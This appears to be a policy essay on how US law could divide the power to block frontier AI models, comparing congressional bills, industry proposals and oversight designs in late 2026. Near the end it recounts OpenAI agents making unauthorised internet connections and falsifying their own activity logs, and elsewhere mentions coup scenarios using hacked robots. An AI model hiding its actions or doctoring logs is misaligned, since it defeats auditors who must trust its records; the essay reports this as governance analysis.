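In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. It would begin by training one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, the partnership would buy more of the newest chips and eventually perhaps all of them, so companies would have to join it to keep working at the frontier. Belfield accepts that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from about four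 to one, but argues that high costs are already concentrating power in very few companies.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied AI projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. The national project is the most secure but the most prone to misuse. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and Belfield does not claim to settle the debate.

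The allied project's high rank on misuse depends on how much influence the allies would have. Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions, with its allies receiving information and offering advice. Allies that objected could leave, and some could withhold something the project needs, such as Taiwan's chips or the Dutch machines that make them. But many of these countries rely on American military protection, which makes it hard to leave. When Washington cut its allies off from Fable 5, their leaders did not discuss the order at the G7 summit days later. The fixed votes Forethought proposes would protect the allies better, but Belfield thinks the United States is unlikely to risk being outvoted.

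### What Mythos changed

In 2025 Forethought predicted that developers would withhold their models' most dangerous abilities from the public for safety reasons. Anthropic did so a year later with Mythos Preview, which made the forecast much less speculative. Forethought had also advised developers to give strong cyber abilities first to the people who protect critical systems, and Project Glasswing was meant to do this. But Forethought wanted several independent groups to monitor even this defensive use, whereas Anthropic at first decided alone who could use the model.

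The model also reduced the need for skilled people in a serious attack, because engineers with no security training could get a working attack from it overnight. A plot that once needed a team of expert hackers, any of whom might reveal it, could now need only two or three people. They might shut down communications during a disputed election, making it harder for opponents to organise. But they would still need soldiers and officials to obey them afterwards.

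In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters get around this by hacking an army's robots, disabling some and using the rest to take control. Mythos makes the hacking more plausible. But the plan works only if robots have replaced much of the army, a change to which Mythos did not contribute.

Mythos also did not give Anthropic a lasting advantage. OpenAI and Google soon had strong security models, and by November anyone could download a model able to break into Firefox. A temporary lead in one skill did not enable Anthropic to defy the government. But if an army relied on robots that shared the same software flaws, even a few weeks' lead might let someone take control of the robots.

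## Can approval be arranged so that no one holds it alone?

A law could divide the power to block AI models among officials, outside auditors and judges. The main bills before Congress in December 2026 would do this only in part, giving most of the power to the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss at any time. They would still improve on the June executive order, which gives a company no way to contest what officials want.

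### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Their bill would let companies release models without approval, but the commerce secretary could stop a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains how this would work.

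The secretary could begin by issuing a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, which would expire after 45 days. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days. The secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding. In every order, the secretary would have to give the grounds for it and the conditions for lifting it. The company could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive every order. A company that defied one could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

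Anthropic had none of these protections in June. Even with them, the secretary could keep a model off the market for 135 days (45 + 90) before needing a new finding, unless the hearing or a judge ended the order sooner. That is seven times as long as the public went without Fable 5. The best models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or about 5 points in 135 days, so a blocked model could be out of date when it came back.

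The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in Anthropic's draft legislation. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives weapons help that isn't publicly available, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The secretary would probably have struggled to justify the order against Fable 5 under this test, since eight other models could produce the same attack code. But the bill's separate exemption for public information counts only sources other than AI models, so a judge might have had to decide whether the other eight models mattered.

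Any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations could receive an emergency order. Only "very large" developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier to continuously assess their precautions. These are companies that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not need a verifier, although its unreleased model might be more dangerous than any on sale.

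Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, and the time limits may change in the final text. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own new duties on audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that stronger state laws would survive under the revision. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

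### MONITOR, SAFE and the kill switch

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Independent organisations would test the models, but the government would decide whether to approve them.

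The SAFE AI Act is a draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before anyone, including the company's own staff, used it. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could limit how fast a company's models improve and in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that affected outsiders.

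Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills. It also divides power the least, because the same government would set the standards, run the tests and block the model. The sponsors promise due process and limit the emergency power to cases of "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

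Most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months, and at the current pace the best models would gain about 21 points in that time. The secretary would almost immediately get the emergency power to stop models, more than a year before most of the bill's other rules applied.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to Homeland Security instead. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would have to report serious incidents to the department within 15 days. After consulting the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies, Homeland Security could order the company to slow the system or shut it down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted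 much of this legislation, began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill also covers only systems that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so it might miss a dangerous model in its first weeks on sale.

| Proposal | Who could block a model | When | Main check on that power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July version | Commerce secretary | At any stage, including development | Expiry dates, a hearing and a court | Revised summary published, full text awaited |
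| MONITOR | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release | Outside organisations do the testing | Just announced |
| SAFE | Commerce secretary | Before internal or public use | Due process, with details to come | Draft open for comment |
| AI Kill Switch | Department of Homeland Security | After an incident | Consultation with other officials | In committee |
| Senate talks | Federal government | Before release | Under negotiation in September | No agreement announced |

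Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators from both parties wanted both a power to block models and a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Such an override will be harder to pass now, since none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

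Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a debate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported. He may be even less willing to sign a bill that limits his own power over AI companies than one that only regulates the companies.

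### Proposals from outside the main bills

Dario Amodei's November essay offers five principles for a law, though critics question the motives behind it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the main measures. Companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally. Independent testers with the same kind of access as employees would examine the model, and the government could block it. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

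The waiting period is the most unusual of these measures because it limits what a company does with its own model. It would reduce the head start a developer gets from having the model first. But to enforce it, a regulator would have to watch the company's research closely, and would learn a great deal about unreleased models.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing down is not enough and want to ban superintelligence permanently. Someone would still have to decide which models the ban covered, because their definition includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", and today's models do so at some tasks and not others. Whoever made that decision would have much the same power as a licensing office.

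Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves the rules and hears appeals. A similar AI body could hire experts at industry salaries and change its tests faster than a government department could.

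FINRA is an imperfect comparison because it oversees about 3,000 firms, so no single firm dominates it. An AI body might have five important members, and they could agree on rules their challengers can't meet. The AI body's power to exclude a company would also need a public check. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision.

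Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who co-wrote the paper on regulating AI companies instead of individual models, suggested a voluntary scheme in 2025. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that chose to take part, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The scheme would be hard to abuse because no official could use it to block a release. But a reckless company could stay out and risk being sued, and a victim of misuse might have nobody to sue.

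Representative Pramila Jayapal would go much further than Ball. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would have to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Requiring charters from Congress would spread the decision among 535 lawmakers, but it would also give every frontier developer a reason to win over as many of them as possible.

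### What each safeguard does

A published threshold lets a company know in advance whether a rule applies, and lets outsiders notice when officials ignore it. But companies can design models to stay just below it. The July FRONTIER text would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

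Written reasons give a judge something to examine, but they can also show attackers which weakness worried the government. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sensibly proposes that officials may classify the contents of a decision record but never its existence. Under that rule, the public would have known about the models that officials are said to have quietly rejected in 2026, even without learning why.

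An expiry date on a restriction helps a company that is afraid to sue, because the restriction ends unless officials renew it. It works badly if officials renew out of habit. Requiring fresh evidence for each renewal would help, although some dangers last for years without producing new evidence.

Fast judicial review is of little use to a company that needs the government's goodwill, as Anthropic did in June. The July bill gives the developer the right to an expedited hearing. Customers such as Legion LegalTech, the software firm that sued over Fable 5, have less to fear from officials and might be more willing to challenge an order, but letting them do so would also bring weak cases and more delay.

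Licensed verifiers could supply the technical skill that judges lack. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, favours competing verifiers that would lose their licences if their work proved unreliable. The FRONTIER text would protect a verifier that had spotted a problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer then failed to make, which gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. But each developer would hire its own verifier, and a company that can choose among several may prefer a lenient one. Officials could also put pressure on verifiers, because a licence could be revoked on the ground that technology has made a verifier's methods obsolete, which is partly a matter of opinion.

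The alternative is for the government to do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. It also warns that a testing requirement has force only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The choice is urgent because, as Hashim and colleagues report, the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

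Disclosing internal use covers the period when only the developer has a model. The July bill would make large developers report catastrophic risks from their models even if nobody outside the company used the models. These reports would be valuable to spies and competitors, so the office that received them would need very good security.

Giving several independent parties access to a dangerous model prevents any one of them from being its only user. Forethought recommended this as a protection against coups. Each additional party is also another possible source of leaks, but that risk is smaller if they all use the model on the developer's machines than if each receives a copy of the weights.

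### Several partly independent centres

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people lose control of AI by giving it away, one decision at a time, until nobody can refuse. Companies can build and release models. Outside evaluators can examine the models and issue warnings but can't stop a release, and governments can regulate only within their borders. They propose what political theorists call polycentric control, in which several partly independent centres each have their own means of influence and watch one another. For example, legislatures could attach conditions to military budgets, and investors could question the companies they own.

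The plan has three stages. First, a company would publish who can stop a model, who can overrule that person, and how long its models take to build and check. It could do this without waiting for competitors. Next, a contract would give an outside supervisor the power to stop certain actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment. All the companies would pay into a common fund for supervisors, so none could punish its supervisor by withholding money. Finally, a law would make the arrangement permanent.

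Banking has a precedent for shared oversight. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house inspected its member banks and suspended or expelled those that failed inspection. But even a regulator with broad powers may not use them fully. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Publishing names and dates is a modest start, and a company could do it without changing any decision. Investors are also an odd choice of watchdog, since Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves argue that investors are betting on speed. The case for several centres is stronger for the people who decide whether to block a model.

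Suppose three bodies review each model. Each would wrongly block 10% of safe models and wrongly clear 20% of dangerous ones, and they make their mistakes independently. The result depends on how many must agree:

| Rule | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of the three can block | 27% | 0.8% |
| Two of the three must agree to block | 2.8% | 10% |
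| All three must agree to block | 0.1% | 49% |

With these invented numbers, requiring two votes is better than relying on one body in both respects. It also prevents a president who controls one body from blocking a model through that body alone. Most of the gain disappears if all three bodies rely on the same test results from the developer, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

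American states could provide some of this independence, because a president can't dismiss a governor. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and 131 became law, according to CCIA, a technology trade group that wants a single national standard. CCIA's complaint about conflicting rules is reasonable, particularly for small companies, but the few companies that build frontier models seem able to bear the cost of dealing with several states. If every state could block a model, though, the strictest one would decide for the whole country whenever a company couldn't leave that state out and still sell the model in the others.

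### Two designs and three cases

In one simple design, a licence, no company may release a model until a single agency approves it, and the agency can withdraw approval at once. The company may sue, but it must keep the model off the market until it wins.

Under a shared brake, companies may release models without approval, but the agency can stop any model for seven days if it gives written reasons. This includes models used only inside a company. To extend the stop, the agency needs the agreement of both a judge and an outside auditor with permanent access to the company. Each extension expires after 90 days. The auditor must report serious dangers to the agency but can't stop a model alone.

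A president could use the licence to punish a company for criticising the government. Without ever refusing approval, officials could keep asking the company for more tests while they approve its rivals. After six months, the best models would have gained about 7 points, and the company would still have no refusal to challenge in court. Automatic approval after a deadline would solve this problem, but an understaffed agency would then let dangerous models through.

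The shared brake would force the officials to act openly and to persuade two outsiders within a week. The officials could still ruin a launch, and could stop every new version for seven days unless the law required new evidence each time. They might also threaten the auditor's licence, or bypass the procedure and phone the company. Neither design can stop a company from giving in to a private request, and a phone call was enough to delay GPT-5.6 in June.

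Suppose a company's newest model can help design a dangerous virus, and the company keeps the model for its own research and tells nobody. The licence fails completely here because the company never applies. Extending the licence to internal use, as SAFE would, gives officials a right to inspect the model, but they can use that right only if they know the model exists.

An auditor inside the company has a better chance of finding out. But the company could run the model on computers the auditor doesn't know about, and even an honest company can miss the signs. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until after an audit in July. The agents had also falsified their own activity logs, which an auditor might have relied on.

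Fines may not deter a company from hiding a model. The July FRONTIER bill sets a maximum of $1 million a day for most violations, or $365 million a year. A company with $20 billion in annual sales might willingly pay that, less than 2% of its sales, for a large lead. And if the auditor discovers the model, the agency may be too friendly with the company to act. Sending the auditor's report to Congress as well would make it harder to ignore.

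If officials learned one morning that attackers were using a closed model to shut down hospitals, both designs would let the agency stop the model by noon, because the shared brake needs only one signature for the first week. The reporting deadlines in the bills would be much too slow if officials relied on them in such a case. The July FRONTIER text gives a verifier 72 hours to refer an imminent danger to the secretary, and the AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident.

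If the officials were wrong, the licence gives them no reason to correct the mistake quickly, and hospitals that used the model for defence also lose it. The shared brake corrects the mistake within a week unless the auditor and the judge make it too. But if the danger is real and the evidence is secret or still incomplete on the seventh day, the judge may let the model return while the attacks continue. Neither design can stop attackers who have downloaded the weights.

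### Too slow, or too easy to abuse?

People who fear disasters object that hearings, auditors and judges take time that an emergency doesn't allow. This is a good argument against requiring several approvals before the first order, but a much weaker one against requiring them afterwards. In June the government stopped Fable 5 within a day of Amazon's call, and requiring the government to convince a judge the following week would not have slowed it down.

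A better version of the objection is that emergency powers come too late. By the time a catastrophe is imminent, a company may already have trained the model, used it internally and lost control of it. Fathom, which supported the FRONTIER Act, asked for tools that would let the government make companies fix weaknesses earlier. Such tools would probably prevent more harm than a faster emergency order, but they would also involve officials in many more decisions, most of them about risks that nobody can yet demonstrate.

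People who distrust the government object that it will abuse any power to block models, whatever the law requires. Safeguards work only if people are willing to use them. A president can appoint a loyal commerce secretary, judges often defer to officials on national security, and companies have shown they would rather negotiate than sue. A law could even make abuse easier by turning a rare and controversial step into a routine one.

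The government has power even when Congress is left out. Officials removed Fable 5 under an export law that was never meant for that purpose and that blocks most lawsuits. A new law would reduce the danger of abuse only if it replaced that power instead of adding to it. The July FRONTIER bill tried to do this by making its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter cited foreign military intelligence, and the bill would not clearly stop a future secretary from citing it again.
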